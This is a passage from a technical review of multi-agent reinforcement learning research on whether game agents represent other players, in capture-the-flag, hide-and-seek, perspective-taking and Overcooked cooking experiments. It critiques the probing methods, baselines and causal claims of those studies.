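Here $f_t$ is the unit's activity at time $t$ and $x_{t,ij}$ is the colour of the pixel at position $i,j$. In one example, the unit for "an opponent is holding the flag" is at first most sensitive to the pixels showing the opponent carrying the flag. Two steps later it is sensitive to both opponents. After another two steps, when someone has tagged the carrier and the flag is back at its base, the sensitivity has moved to the status information on the screen.

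We would expect this from a unit that represents the flag's status and uses whatever part of the image reveals it, including the opponent when he is visible evidence about the flag. But the example covers only one scene, and the maps measure sensitivity only to the current image, so they can't show how the unit uses information from earlier steps. A clearer test would be to hide the flag display in recorded games and check whether the two units still follow the facts.

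The other easy route is the reward. Jaderberg and colleagues note that the agents had no direct access to the 13 events, but the network received the previous step's reward as an input. Three of the events are a teammate picking up, capturing or returning a flag, and another three are opponents doing the same. The weight for each event started as a separate random number between 0.1 and 10, with a minus sign for bad events, so the size of the reward largely identifies the event. One step after a teammate picks up the flag, the network receives the particular number for that event. A unit that switched on at this number and off at the number for a teammate's capture would track the teammate's possession of the flag quite well. It would be wrong when an opponent tagged the teammate, because none of the 13 events covers that.

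The self-play baseline lacked this help. Its reward was the game's standard points, which are zero for a teammate's pickup and for all three flag events by opponents. This may partly explain why the baseline developed fewer selective units, and it has nothing to do with the variety of its co-players.

All the agents trained on two additional tasks. In *pixel control*, the network learns which actions would change different parts of the image the most. In *reward prediction*, it learns to predict rewards from short sequences of three observations. Since a teammate's pickup brings a reward, this second task partly trains the network to predict what the teammate is about to do with the flag. The researchers describe the agents' knowledge as emerging spontaneously, "purely through RL-based training". Nobody trained the agents to answer the 40 questions, but the reward signal was close to a label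 for flag events.

### What the questions leave out

The probe questions mostly concern flags, bases, who is in view and where the agent itself is or will be. They support a narrower claim than the news coverage, which presented the agents as good judges of other players. PBS's *DeepMind AI agents team up to trounce humans at video games*, for example, included predicting how others will behave among the complex social interactions that the agents could handle.

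Few of the features concern intentions. The closest are those about another player's state a moment later, such as whether the teammate will be holding the flag in 20 steps. A probe can score well on such a feature without any forecast, because the current state usually still holds 20 steps later. If the teammate carries the flag eight times in a game, for eight seconds each time, the state changes within 20 steps only during the 20 steps before each pickup and the 20 steps before each carry ends. Those are 320 of the game's 4,500 steps, so predicting no change is right 93% of the time. A test of intentions would have to score those 320 steps separately.

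The questions also leave out traits, such as a teammate's aim or tendency to stay near its own base. Population training gives agents an incentive to learn about these traits, but how strong an incentive is uncertain. The matchmaking favoured players of similar skill, and many of the 30 agents were closely related because weaker agents copied stronger ones. The researchers list the difficulty of keeping a population diverse among the limitations of their method.

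None of the questions is about what another player believes, either. An agent can answer "Did I see my teammate recently?" from its own view, without considering what its teammate saw.

The agents' teamwork does not prove that they keep track of each other. In a version of the game without opponents, pairs of identical agents scored 37 flags per match on average, compared with 23 for pairs whose network lacked the slow recurrent part. The researchers attribute the difference to a coordination strategy that only the full agent learned. But the agents in each pair were copies of one policy, so if that policy contains a habit that suits a partner with the same habit, they will coordinate even if neither keeps track of the other.

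Playing with humans was a harder test, since no human took part in training. Jaderberg and colleagues report that participants in a survey rated the agents as more collaborative than the human players. Humans beat a pair of agents only when they had an agent as a teammate, and they won 5% of those games. The agents were clearly useful to unfamiliar partners. An agent could achieve this by recognising what each partner is like, or by playing in a way that suits nearly everyone, for instance by bringing home flags quickly and tagging opponents on the way. The tournament results fit both explanations.

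Finally, the study shows that the information is present, but not that the agents use it. The researchers did not switch off the teammate unit to see whether the agent would play differently. The probes read the hidden states, but the policy takes as input only the internal variables computed from them, so information in the hidden states affects the agent's actions only if it also reaches those variables. Later work on single-agent games has examined whether agents use such information. For example, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* concludes that a Sokoban agent uses the concepts found in its network to form plans.

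### Two testers on a fixed map

One experiment bears on whether the agents adjust to particular opponents. Jaderberg and colleagues asked two professional games testers to look for weaknesses in a fixed pair of trained agents. The testers could talk to each other and played on one complex map that the agents had not seen in training. After six hours they were winning consistently. They had mapped the agents' preferred routes and planned their flag captures to avoid them.

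On maps that changed with every game, the same approach failed. After twelve hours of practice, the testers had won only 25% of games and drawn 6.3%. IEEE Spectrum's *DeepMind gets software agents to work together* reports that the *Science* version also gives both figures, but describes the agents' defeat on a fixed map only in a supplement. Against the agents with delayed vision, the testers won 30% of games.

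The testers modeled the agents in the ordinary sense that they observed the agents' habits, wrote them down and planned around them. If the agents did anything comparable, it was not good enough to stop the testers. Repeated captures by the same unguarded route are strong evidence of where opponents will go next, and a player who used that evidence would start guarding the route.

The contest was uneven, though, because the testers could learn from one game to the next for six hours while the agents' weights stayed fixed. The agents could store what they learned about the testers only in their hidden states and external memory. If these started empty in each game, as is usual, the agents had only the five minutes of that game to learn about the testers.

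Training had not prepared the agents for this either. Almost every training game had a new map and a new mix of players, none of whom had spent hours studying the agents. Remembering that one opponent avoids a particular corridor would rarely have earned extra reward. These agents beat most humans on new maps, yet kept to their preferred routes against two people who had learned to avoid those routes. The failure is better evidence about these agents than about what agents could learn under other conditions, for which it is weak evidence.

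## An opponent's view in hide-and-seek agents

In hide-and-seek, a hider's reward depends on what the seeker can see. The hider is safe as long as it doesn't appear in the seeker's current observation, but it never receives that observation and has to judge from its own. The 40 questions that Jaderberg and colleagues asked about their capture-the-flag agents did not include what another player could see.

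"I see the seeker" and "the seeker sees me" are different facts, since each player sees only part of its surroundings:

| | Seeker sees hider | Seeker doesn't see hider |
|---|---|---|
| **Hider sees seeker** | They face each other | The hider watches the seeker from behind |
| **Hider doesn't see seeker** | The seeker is behind the hider's back | A wall separates them, or they stand back to back |

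Walls block the hider's and the seeker's views alike, so if the hider sees the seeker, whether the seeker also sees the hider depends only on which way the seeker is facing. If the hider doesn't see the seeker, its current view gives little evidence about whether the seeker sees it, and the hider would have to remember where the seeker was and where the seeker was heading.

### A hider trained from images

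*Visual Hide and Seek* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2019) tests whether a hider's network encodes *self-visibility*, meaning whether the seeker can see the hider. The hider receives a 120-degree first-person image of a square arena with obstacles, and can move forward or back, turn left or right, or stand still. It gains a reward of 0.001 for each step it survives and loses 1 when the seeker touches it, which ends the game.

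The scripted seeker heads for the hider when the hider is visible, then for the hider's last seen position, and then visits a fixed series of points. Games start with the two players facing each other and last up to 1,000 steps.

The hider's network is feedforward, so it has no memory and works only from the current image. The researchers attribute many of the captures to this. The network's internal activity $h$ is a function of the current image $o$, so $I(h; z \mid o) = 0$ for every fact $z$ about the seeker. A good probe score can therefore only mean that training made information in the pixels easier to read.

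Chen and colleagues trained seven versions of the hider from scratch. The basic hider moves at 2 units a second and its seeker at 1.5. A slower hider moves at 1 unit a second, and a faster one can accelerate. Two versions face a seeker that wanders at random until it sees the hider, and one of these also plays on maps with randomly placed obstacles. The last two, one of them fast, receive an additional *visibility reward*. They gain 0.001 for each step the seeker doesn't see them and lose 0.001 for each step it does.

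The researchers then fitted logistic regression probes to the activity in the middle of each network, using labels from the game engine. One probe predicted whether the hider saw the seeker, and the other whether the seeker saw the hider. They fitted the same probes to networks with random weights as an untrained baseline. The table shows probe accuracy for the trained network first and the untrained one second.

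| Hider | Steps survived | Games survived | Hider sees seeker | Seeker sees hider | Gain in last probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 500 | 45.36% | 90.83% / 76.83% | 75.17% / 64.42% | 10.75 |
| Faster | 526 | 34.02% | 89.67% / 72.92% | 77.92% / 60.17% | 17.75 |
| Slower | 73 | 1.03% | 83.50% / 78.33% | 81.08% / 68.92% | 12.16 |
| Random seeker | 277 | 22.68% | 96.42% / 77.83% | 94.58% / 64.92% | 29.66 |
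| Random seeker and maps | 291 | 17.53% | 95.92% / 79.08% | 95.00% / 71.17% | 23.83 |
| Visibility reward | 236 | 18.56% | 95.75% / 77.50% | 94.92% / 66.17% | 28.75 |
| Visibility reward, faster | 406 | 32.99% | 78.08% / 72.23% | 63.17% / 60.00% | 3.17 |

All seven trained hiders did better on self-visibility than their untrained versions, but the margins varied widely. Nearly all the probe accuracies are whole multiples of 1/1,200, which suggests test sets of 1,200 images. With that many images, chance could easily produce the 3-point gap for the fast hider with the visibility reward, but the gaps of 24 to 30 points are far too large to be due to chance.

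### What the self-visibility probe read

A probe for "the seeker sees me" can score well on a network that encodes only "I see the seeker" if the two facts usually coincide. Suppose the seeker is in view in 500 of 1,000 images, and it sees the hider in 450 of those and in 100 of the other 500. A probe could then reach 85% accuracy on a network that encodes only whether the seeker is in view. Chen and colleagues don't report how often the two facts coincided or how common each one was.

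If both probes used the same images, their scores on the untrained network give a minimum for how often the two facts differed. For the hider with the random seeker, the untrained network's probe for "I see the seeker" was right 77.83% of the time. If the two facts had agreed in 95% of images, that probe's answers would also have been right about self-visibility at least 72.83% of the time. The probe fitted for self-visibility was right only 64.92% of the time. The two facts must therefore have differed in about 13% of images or more, so a network that encoded only whether the seeker was in view could have supported an accuracy of at most about 87% on self-visibility.

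The trained network reached 94.58%, so its activity must have carried other information about the seeker, most likely which way it was facing. The same calculation supports this conclusion for the other two high scorers. This is decent evidence that these hiders' networks distinguish a seeker that is looking at the hider from one that isn't, but an object tracker that recorded headings would also make that distinction.

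Comparing the hiders with each other is harder. The basic hider learned to turn its back on the seeker and run, so the seeker often saw it when it didn't see the seeker. At those times, its image contains almost no information about self-visibility, and no network could infer much about it. The untrained scores range from 60% to 71%, which suggests that each hider's probe used images from that hider's own games. If so, the basic hider's low score may be due to where it pointed its camera. Testing all seven networks on the same images would settle this.

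The fast hider with the visibility reward has the lowest self-visibility score in the table, although its behavior suggests that it kept track of the seeker's view. When neither player could see the other, it was the most likely of the seven to move next into a position where it could watch the seeker unseen, and it often followed the seeker from behind. The relevant information may be in later layers than the one the researchers probed, or a habit of approaching the seeker's back may be enough to explain the behavior.

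### Does weakness produce better features?

Chen and colleagues plotted self-visibility accuracy against survival time, with one point for each hider, and fitted a parabola. Accuracy was highest at middling survival times. They argue that a moderately disadvantaged hider has to learn rich features to compensate, while a strong one can just react when the seeker gets close, and a very weak one hardly learns at all. In the abstract of the published version, *Visual Hide and Seek* (2020), they also claim that weakness causes agents to learn more useful features.

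Seven points are weak evidence for this curve, because a parabola has three adjustable parameters and will often seem to fit so few points fairly well. More importantly, the three hiders at the top of the curve all move at the basic hider's speed, so their bodies are not weaker. Two of them faced a random seeker. The third received the visibility reward, which is close to giving the network the probe's label during training. The critic has to predict this reward and shares its lower layers with the policy, so the reward directly shapes the features.

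Speed is the cleanest test of weakness, because two pairs of hiders differ in nothing else. These are their gains over the untrained baseline, in percentage points:

| | Basic speed | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| No visibility reward | 10.75 | 17.75 |
| Visibility reward | 28.75 | 3.17 |

Extra speed goes with much worse features in the second row, as the researchers would predict, but with better features in the first. The only hider slower than its seeker gained 12.16 points, barely more than the basic hider. Each figure comes from a single trained network, so nobody knows how much it would change if the researchers retrained the hider.

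The seeker's randomness is a more plausible cause of good features than its weakness. A hider can do fairly well with a fixed escape route if the seeker visits the same points in the same order on the same map, but when the seeker wanders, the hider has to look at it to know whether it is safe. The researchers similarly attribute their three best scores to those hiders having to attend to the seeker more often.

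### Forts and ramps

The hide-and-seek agents of Baker and colleagues at OpenAI are known mostly for their use of tools. Teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers play among walls, movable boxes and ramps. Any agent can grab a box or ramp and lock it in place, and only that agent's team can unlock it. The seekers can't move for the first 40% of the game. After that, the hiders receive a reward of 1 at each step if all of them are hidden and -1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers receive the opposite reward.

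Over hundreds of millions of games, the two teams went through six phases:

1. Seekers chase and hiders run away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders push boxes together into forts and lock them.
3. After another 75 million, seekers drag ramps to the forts and jump in.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders take the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there before building.
5. By 380 million games, seekers use a locked ramp to climb onto a box, then ride the box to the fort.
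6. Hiders lock every box before they build.

These agents have a recurrent network, so they could keep track of a seeker that has gone out of view, unlike the hider in *Visual Hide and Seek*. They also need less perceptual skill, because the policy network receives the positions and velocities of visible agents as numbers. Only a probe for a hidden seeker would therefore be informative, and Baker and colleagues did not run one.

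Giving the critic information hidden from the agent helped training. When the researchers restricted the critic to what the agent could see, training never got past the third phase with the same computing budget. But the critic's full view covers boxes and ramps as well as opponents, so it isn't clear that the information about opponents was responsible.

### A memory test with boxes

Baker and colleagues tested their agents' abilities with five transfer tests. In Lock and Return, the agent has to find a box, lock it and return to where it started. In Sequential Lock, it has to discover the order in which four boxes can be locked. One construction test requires placing boxes on marked sites, and the other requires building a shelter around a cylinder. For these four tests, the researchers continued training the hide-and-seek agents on the new task. They compared them with agents trained from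 scratch and with agents first trained to explore through rewards for reaching situations they had rarely visited. The hide-and-seek agents did slightly better on three of the four. On the shelter test, they reached the same final reward as agents trained from scratch, but more slowly.

Object Counting, the fifth test, is closest to a probe. The agent can't move and watches six boxes as each goes left or right at random and disappears behind a wall. Long after the last box has gone, a classifier predicts from the agent's hidden state how many went left. The researchers froze the policy and trained only the classifier, which has one layer of 64 units before its output. Always answering "three" would be right 31% of the time if both directions are equally likely, so doing better than that requires memory of what happened.

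The hide-and-seek agents scored slightly below the exploring agents, which had never faced an opponent. The result also depended on when the researchers froze the policy. Agents from the first phase, which only ran and chased, did extremely well and beat every baseline, but agents from later phases had lost the ability. Progress in strategy didn't bring better memory for hidden objects, at least not that this classifier could detect. Baker and colleagues suspect that the test measures something only loosely related to the skills that emerged, such as navigation and tool use.

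All five tests are single-agent tasks, and the researchers filled the inputs for other players with zeros. None of the tests measures what the agents encode about an opponent's position, view or plans. The evidence that these hiders take seekers into account is therefore entirely behavioural.

### Why a hider might lock a ramp

The hiders lock the ramps before the seekers can move, so the seekers can't use them. Reinforcement learning can produce this apparent foresight even if the hiders have no internal expectation that the seekers will use the ramps.

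The simplest alternative explanation is that hiders defend ramps out of habit. In the third phase, hiders lost many games in which a ramp stood near their fort. Hiders that happened to move a ramp away or lock it lost less often, so training made those actions more likely. The seekers' use of ramps would explain why the habit formed, but a hider wouldn't have to represent what seekers would do. Its policy would only need to connect an unlocked ramp with dragging and locking it. The timing fits this account, since ramp defence appeared only after about 10 million games against seekers that used ramps.

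The hiders may also have learned something more general about objects, such as that a fort is less safe when ramps are near it. This would help them on new maps, but it is not knowledge about seekers. The same training could teach hiders to lock ramps even if no seeker ever touched one, as long as wind sometimes blew an unlocked ramp into the fort and knocked a hole in it.

Baker and colleagues tried a variant of hide-and-seek that shows how much agents can achieve by treating opponents as objects. Hiders had to protect food from seekers, and the researchers expected them to build a large fort around it. Instead, the hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner during the preparation phase and walled them in with boxes.

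Self-play also gave the hiders little reason to distinguish between seekers. A direct test would place late-phase hiders against seekers from the second phase, which haven't learned to use ramps. Hiders acting from habit would keep locking the ramps, while hiders that predicted what these particular seekers would do might stop after seeing enough of them to tell the difference. The researchers tested their agents, without further training, on unfamiliar games with extra hiders, ramps and boxes, but these tests didn't include different opponents.

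### Hiders trained to predict the seeker

Some hiders model the seeker because researchers trained them to. In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay*, Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues (2019) used a game called Cache, in which the hider conceals an object such as a cup or a tomato in a simulated room. They saw little evidence that a standard recurrent network could learn the step-by-step reasoning needed for perspective-taking, so they gave the hider a separate module for it.

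The hider first explores the room and builds an internal map. The module then considers ten places from which to hide the object, five that look promising and five chosen at random. For each place it samples three ways of hiding the object, and for each of these it simulates 50 searches by a seeker moving through the internal map. The longer the simulated seeker takes, the more likely the hider is to choose that place.

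After each game, the hider replays the real seeker's path in its internal map, and training adjusts the simulated seeker to match the real seeker's action probabilities. The real seeker's policy therefore serves as a training label, which the hiders in the other two games did not have.

The resulting hider was good in familiar rooms, where human seekers found 77% of the objects it hid, compared with 80% of those hidden by people. In new rooms, they found 90% of its objects. Weihs and colleagues also probed the agents' recurrent activity for facts about objects and space, but not for what the seeker could see. For example, a linear probe could tell whether an object was inside or behind another with 71.5% accuracy, against 63.4% for the best alternative network.

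Later work from the *Visual Hide and Seek* group also switched to explicit training. In *Visual Perspective Taking for Opponent Behavior Modeling*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) trained a robot hider to predict, as an image, what a scripted seeker would see up to 100 steps later if the hider followed a given path. A second network used the predicted image to judge whether the seeker would catch the hider. In simulation, this second network was right in 88.45% of new cases, compared with 76.61% when the first network predicted the hider's own future view instead.

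This shows that the seeker's view is useful for avoiding capture, though part of the gap may come from the extra information that the seeker's real views added to the training data. More recent work in robotics, such as *Latent Emission-Augmented Perspective-Taking (LEAPT) for Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), also builds in perspective taking.

### Food that another agent can see

In hide-and-seek, many things change at once when the seeker turns its head. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2019) reports a more controlled experiment, based on earlier research with chimpanzees. In that research, a low-ranking chimpanzee got more food when a dominant one couldn't see some of it.

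The artificial version places a learning agent, the subordinate, on a small grid with a motionless dominant agent and one piece of food. The subordinate receives a reward of 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can't see and a penalty of 1,000 for eating food that the dominant can see. Both agents have a 180-degree field of view. The food's position, the dominant's position and the direction the dominant faces all vary, so the subordinate can't decide from any one of them alone.

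The researchers trained four versions of the subordinate, with different coordinate systems for vision and movement. After 20 million steps of training, they tested the subordinate from every possible starting arrangement. The most successful version, whose inputs and movements were relative to its own position and heading, ate the food in 93.38% of cases where the dominant couldn't see the food and left it alone in 99.3% of cases where the dominant could. In three of the four versions, a linear probe could reliably decode whether the dominant saw the food. The probe's accuracy rose from the raw input through the network's layers and fell slightly near the output.

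This is better evidence that an agent can learn to compute what another agent sees than the self-visibility scores are, because a probe on the raw input serves as a baseline and the fact concerns a third object, the food. The agent's behaviour also depends on that fact in a way that a habit of approaching or avoiding the dominant would not explain.

This is still little evidence that the subordinate models the dominant as an agent. The subordinate receives the dominant's orientation as an input, and the grid has no obstacles, so the dominant sees the food whenever the food is in front of it. If the dominant were replaced by a lamp that lit half the grid and made the food in its light poisonous, the subordinate would face the same problem and could solve it with the same network.

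Labash and colleagues call the skill only "level 0" perspective taking, because their agents needed thousands of episodes of the very same task, while children and chimpanzees solve such problems without training. They also point out that the chimpanzee experiments used obstacles to hide the food. With obstacles, knowing where someone is facing is not enough to work out what they can see. *Beyond Recognition* (2025) found a similar gap in vision-language models, which handle both images and text: detecting a figure's orientation correctly did not guarantee getting its perspective right.

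Competitive feeding can also test whether an agent tracks what its competitor knows, since the competitor may have seen the food earlier or missed a later change. Michelson, Sanyal and colleagues (2024) built a set of such tasks in *Standoff*. A small recurrent network with no special mechanism for modelling others became highly accurate when trained on the full variety of tasks, but it had trouble generalising. An agent that had learned a reusable rule about what others see and know should have less trouble with a new arrangement of the same game.

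## A partner's abilities in cooperative cooking agents

The subordinate agent in Labash and colleagues' experiment needed only one observation to work out what the dominant agent saw. A partner's speed is harder to learn, because a cook that is standing still may be slow, or may be fast and between two actions. An agent has to combine observations from many steps to tell which.

In a NeurIPS 2025 study, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained agents to cook with partners of different speeds, then probed the agents' hidden states for those speeds. They found that the speeds were easiest to decode when the agent had met many partners and could also decide what each partner worked on.

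### Fast and slow cooks

The kitchens come from Overcooked-AI, a research version of a video game in which two cooks make soup together. The work is split into putting ingredients into a pot and serving the soup. Serving means fetching a bowl, filling it and delivering it. The cooks share the reward for each delivered soup. Each of the five kitchens is at most five squares by five.

The partner consists of two trained networks with fixed weights, one for each subtask. Partners differ only in their two *cooldowns*, the number of time steps they wait between actions on each subtask. A partner with cooldowns of 1 and 9 prepares ingredients quickly and serves slowly. During training, each cooldown was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9, which gives 36 kinds of partner. For evaluation, the researchers drew the cooldowns from 0, 2, 3, 8 and 10. Of the 25 possible evaluation pairs, only the four made up of 2s and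 3s could also occur in training.

The agent is an ordinary recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers. It has no component for modelling its partner and is not given the partner's speeds during training. It received rewards for delivered soups and, for the first 5 million of 15 million training steps, small rewards for putting onions in the pot and cooking them. Its only unusual feature is an extra action that sets which subtask the partner works on. A team makes more soup if the partner does what it is fast at, so knowing the partner's speeds would help the agent use this action well.

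The agent's own speed also mattered, so the researchers gave it a cooldown of 2 on both subtasks. Slower agents struggled to learn an effective policy. Faster agents learned a policy that did not depend on the partner's properties at all, presumably because they could do most of the work themselves. An agent may therefore have little use for information about its partner, even in a cooperative game.

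### Three training conditions

Mon-Williams and colleagues compared this full version with two other recurrent agents. The *single-partner* agent trained with one unchanging partner. The *non-influential* agent trained with the whole range of partners but could not choose their subtasks. The researchers used a fourth agent, which had no memory, only to compare performance.

With unfamiliar partners, the full agent earned more than the single-partner agent and the agent without memory. It also assigned work better. Partners spent more time on ingredients the more their speeds favoured ingredients over serving, and this correlation was strongest with the full agent.

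The higher reward would be weak evidence by itself, because agents often do badly with new partners simply from reaching situations they didn't encounter in training. In *OvercookedV2*, Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) trained ten agents separately by self-play in standard Overcooked kitchens and then paired them up. In one kitchen, agents scored 199 with their own copies and 138 with each other. The researchers then repeated the training, but started episodes from situations that had come up in games between different agents. Each agent still played only with its own copies, so it couldn't learn to tell partners apart, but its score with the other agents rose to 193. In another kitchen, the gap shrank from 104 points to 44.

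Agents therefore did worse with unfamiliar partners mostly because those partners led them into unfamiliar situations. Training with varied partners also exposes an agent to more situations, which may explain some of the full agent's lead over the single-partner agent. The correlation between partners' speed and their assigned tasks is better evidence than this lead that the agent adapts to its partner, because experience with more situations wouldn't by itself lead an agent to assign serving to partners who serve quickly.

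### Probing for speed

To find out what the hidden states contained, the researchers recorded each agent with 46 partners in five kitchens, with 20 random seeds for each combination. That makes 920 episodes per kitchen for each of the three recurrent agents. For a chosen time $t$, they averaged the hidden states from the start of the episode up to $t$:

$$\bar{h}_t = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{k=1}^{t} h_k$$

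The researchers then fitted linear probes to predict the partner's speed at one subtask from this average, with a separate probe for each subtask and each value of $t$. They scored the probes with a version of accuracy that accounts for how far a wrong answer is from the correct speed.

At the start of an episode, the probes did no better than the baseline, but their accuracy rose for all three agents as the episode went on. It was highest for the full agent, lower for the single-partner agent and lowest for the non-influential agent. Two-dimensional maps of the hidden states showed the same order, with the full agent's states most clearly arranged by the difference between the partner's two speeds.

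### What averaging adds

We would expect accuracy to rise if the agent gradually built up an estimate of its partner's speed, but averaging the hidden states would produce the same rise even if the agent didn't.

Suppose each hidden state records only whether the partner acted in the latest step. Fast partners act in half of all steps, slow partners act in a fifth, and the two kinds are equally common. A probe on a single hidden state can identify the kind of partner correctly 65% of the time. The average of the hidden states over 25 steps equals the share of steps in which the partner acted, and if the steps are independent, a probe on this average is right about 95% of the time. The averaging creates an estimate of the partner's speed that no single hidden state contains.

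An untrained network might therefore do well on this test. Random weights gradually lose information about past steps, but here each hidden state needs to reflect only the last step or two. For their baseline, Mon-Williams and colleagues gave the probe random numbers rather than hidden states. These carry no information about the episode, so the baseline measures only how well a probe can guess from how common each speed is. An untrained network would have shown how much the observations and the averaging reveal about the partner's speed, and a probe on a single late hidden state would have avoided the averaging problem.

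*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) shows why the choice of baseline matters, although its language model learned from records of chess games instead of by playing with others. The study probed the model for the players' Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill. A probe on a model with random weights was off by only 215 points on average, because most players in the data had similar ratings. The study therefore switched to distinguishing players rated below 1550 from those above 2050, and the trained model did significantly better than the random one on this task.

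The other study, *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026), had language models play repeated games with two actions and probed their activity for facts about the opponent. As a baseline without any network, it also fitted a linear predictor directly to the record of the game. This baseline predicted the opponent's fixed strategy, which is how often it plays each action, almost as well as the probe did. For facts that are not simple counts, such as which of two described types the opponent belonged to, the baseline stayed near chance. A cook's speed is also a rate, so much of it may be readable from the record of an episode alone.

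The single-partner agent partly makes up for the missing baseline in the cooking study. Its partner's speeds never changed in training, so it had nothing to gain by learning to infer them, yet probes could still decode the speeds of new partners from its hidden states to some extent. This gives a rough idea of how well probes can decode partners' speeds from any trained cook. The evidence that the full agent learned to represent partners is how much better the probes do on it than on the single-partner agent.

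The probe may also have memorised individual partners, because the researchers held out episodes and not partners. With 46 partners and 128 numbers in each average, a linear probe can generally fit any set of labels for the partners, as long as their hidden states are distinguishable. Partners differ only in speed, so distinguishing them requires some information about speed, but a probe that has learned 46 separate cases may fail on a new pair of cooldowns. The two-dimensional maps suggest that the full agent's hidden state represents speed at least somewhat consistently.

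### Does influence make the difference?

Most surprisingly, the non-influential agent, which had met many partners, ended up below the agent that had met only one. If we take this at face value, a variety of partners is not enough to make an agent represent them. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) similarly notes, citing earlier work, that an agent trained with a population of partners tends to learn one fixed policy that suits them all reasonably well instead of adapting to each.

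A plausible reason is that knowing the partner's speed would rarely change what the agent does. If the partner is going to prepare ingredients whatever happens, the agent should mostly serve, whether the partner is fast or slow. Training would therefore do little to make the agent retain that information.

However, the non-influential and single-partner agents differ in two ways at once, and one combination is missing:

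| Training partners | Agent assigns subtasks | Agent can't assign subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Many | Speed most decodable | Speed least decodable |
| One | In between | Not tested |

We would need to compare the two cells in the right-hand column to find out how variety affects an agent without influence. The ranking of the other three cells doesn't show whether variety helps such an agent a little, has no effect or hurts it.

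The comparison in the top row is cleaner because these two agents differ only in influence. But influence also changes what an agent sees. The full agent can try its partner at both subtasks early on. The non-influential agent's partner switched subtasks halfway through, apparently within each episode. Until then, the agent had no evidence of the partner's speed at the second subtask, because the two cooldowns are independent. So even if the agent's memory were perfect, a probe might score 80% for the subtask the agent had seen and 30% for the other, for a mean of 55%.

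A partner's current subtask can also indicate its abilities. If the full agent usually gives its partner the subtask that the partner is faster at, a partner who is currently serving is probably a fast server. A probe could therefore decode serving speed from a hidden state that records only the partner's current activity. The agent must have learned something about the partner earlier to make a good assignment, but it may no longer hold that information in memory.

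The researchers could separate these explanations by recording one set of episodes and feeding the same observations to all three networks. Any remaining difference in probe accuracy would come from how each network had learned to process them.

More training runs would also help. Mon-Williams and colleagues trained five networks for each kitchen and type of agent and kept the one with the highest reward, so an unusual network could affect the ranking. They also did not change the hidden state to see whether the agent would assign work differently. For future work, they suggest transplanting a hidden state from one episode to another.

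These objections least affect the behavioural conclusion that an ordinary recurrent agent can learn from reward to give unfamiliar partners work that suits them. Its hidden states also probably carry more information about partners' speeds than those of the other two agents, at least in the episodes each agent played. The evidence does not establish that influence causes the agent to build a lasting estimate of each partner's speed.

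Influence is not necessary for an agent to learn from a co-player's history. In *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025) studied a game in which four agents see their neighbours' last actions and are rewarded for predicting what the others will do. When all four learned together, they settled on a shared routine. Recurrent agents scored 9.97, and agents that received no observations scored 8.94. When the researchers replaced two of the agents with players that followed fixed policies, the recurrent agents' score fell to 4.80.

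They then trained new agents alongside two fixed players that repeated a cycle of actions, starting each episode at a random point in the cycle. Now the recurrent agents learned to recognise the cycles, agents without memory did worse, and agents without observations failed. The recurrent agents' actions also shared much more information with their hidden states than before. These agents could not influence the fixed players, but their reward depended on knowing where each player was in its cycle.

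This game created unusually direct pressure because it rewarded prediction itself. Still, it suggests that letting agents assign subtasks is only one way to make a partner's properties matter.

### A partner who changes halfway

In a second experiment, Mon-Williams and colleagues changed the partner's speeds during the episode. The partner was fast at preparing ingredients and slow at serving for the first 300 of 600 steps, and the reverse for the rest. Half of the agent's training episodes had included such a change, at a random time between 30% and 70% of the way through.

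In all three kitchens tested, soup production recovered after the change. The agent had its partner spend most of the first half on ingredients and most of the second half on serving. The averaged hidden states also moved from the region typical of an unchanging partner with the first set of speeds to the region typical of an unchanging partner with the second set.

The agent therefore doesn't rely only on a partner's early behaviour, but a simple rule could produce the same result. The agent could leave its partner on a subtask while work is going well and move it to the other subtask when progress is slow. To follow this rule, the agent must remember the last few actions, but it doesn't need to estimate how fast the partner is at the subtask it isn't doing. When the partner's speeds at the two subtasks reverse, work slows down, so the agent moves the partner to the subtask it is now faster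 at.

Testing the agent with partners who are slow at both subtasks would distinguish the two explanations. With cooldowns of 8 and 10, the rule would keep moving the partner back and forth between subtasks, whereas an agent that remembered both speeds would settle on the slightly faster subtask. Both values are in the evaluation set, so the recorded episodes may already be enough to tell which explanation is correct.

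### Cooking blind

The third experiment restricts the agent's view to its own square. The agent observes its own position, the direction it is facing and what it is holding, but not its partner, the pot or the counters. The partner only prepares ingredients, so there are no subtasks to assign. Partners differ in how often they act at random, and the six test partners do so 0%, 5%, 10%, 90%, 95% or 100% of the time.

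Over five kitchens and ten random seeds for each partner, the agent trained with many partners delivered 9.43 soups per episode, compared with 5.8 for the agent trained with a single partner and 1.08 for the agent without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that structured partner modelling emerges even in blind agents. However, they did not probe the blind agents, so they base this conclusion on the number of soups delivered.

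We can learn little about partners from the lowest score, because a blind agent without memory would have trouble making soup even alone. It can't track how many onions it has put in the pot, or whether it has just tried and failed to fill a bowl.

The gap between 9.43 and 5.8 is more interesting, but it has two possible explanations. The agent may work out how reliable its partner is from its own experience, such as whether soup is ready when it expects it. It may also have learned one cautious routine that works with everyone, such as adding some onions itself before it tries to serve. An agent trained with one partner would have no reason to learn such a routine. The researchers expected agents to do more of the work with weaker partners. Counting the onions that the blind agent fetched with each partner would show whether it does this.

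If blind agents track their partners' reliability, that would be evidence against the idea that an agent models its partner only if it can direct the partner's work. Reliability also matters here because one of the agents has to fill the pot.

### Other agents that learn from history

*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) found similar adaptation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game of mixed interests in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player receives 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, it receives 2 and the other loses 1. Each game has 100 rounds, and agents are not told whom they are playing.

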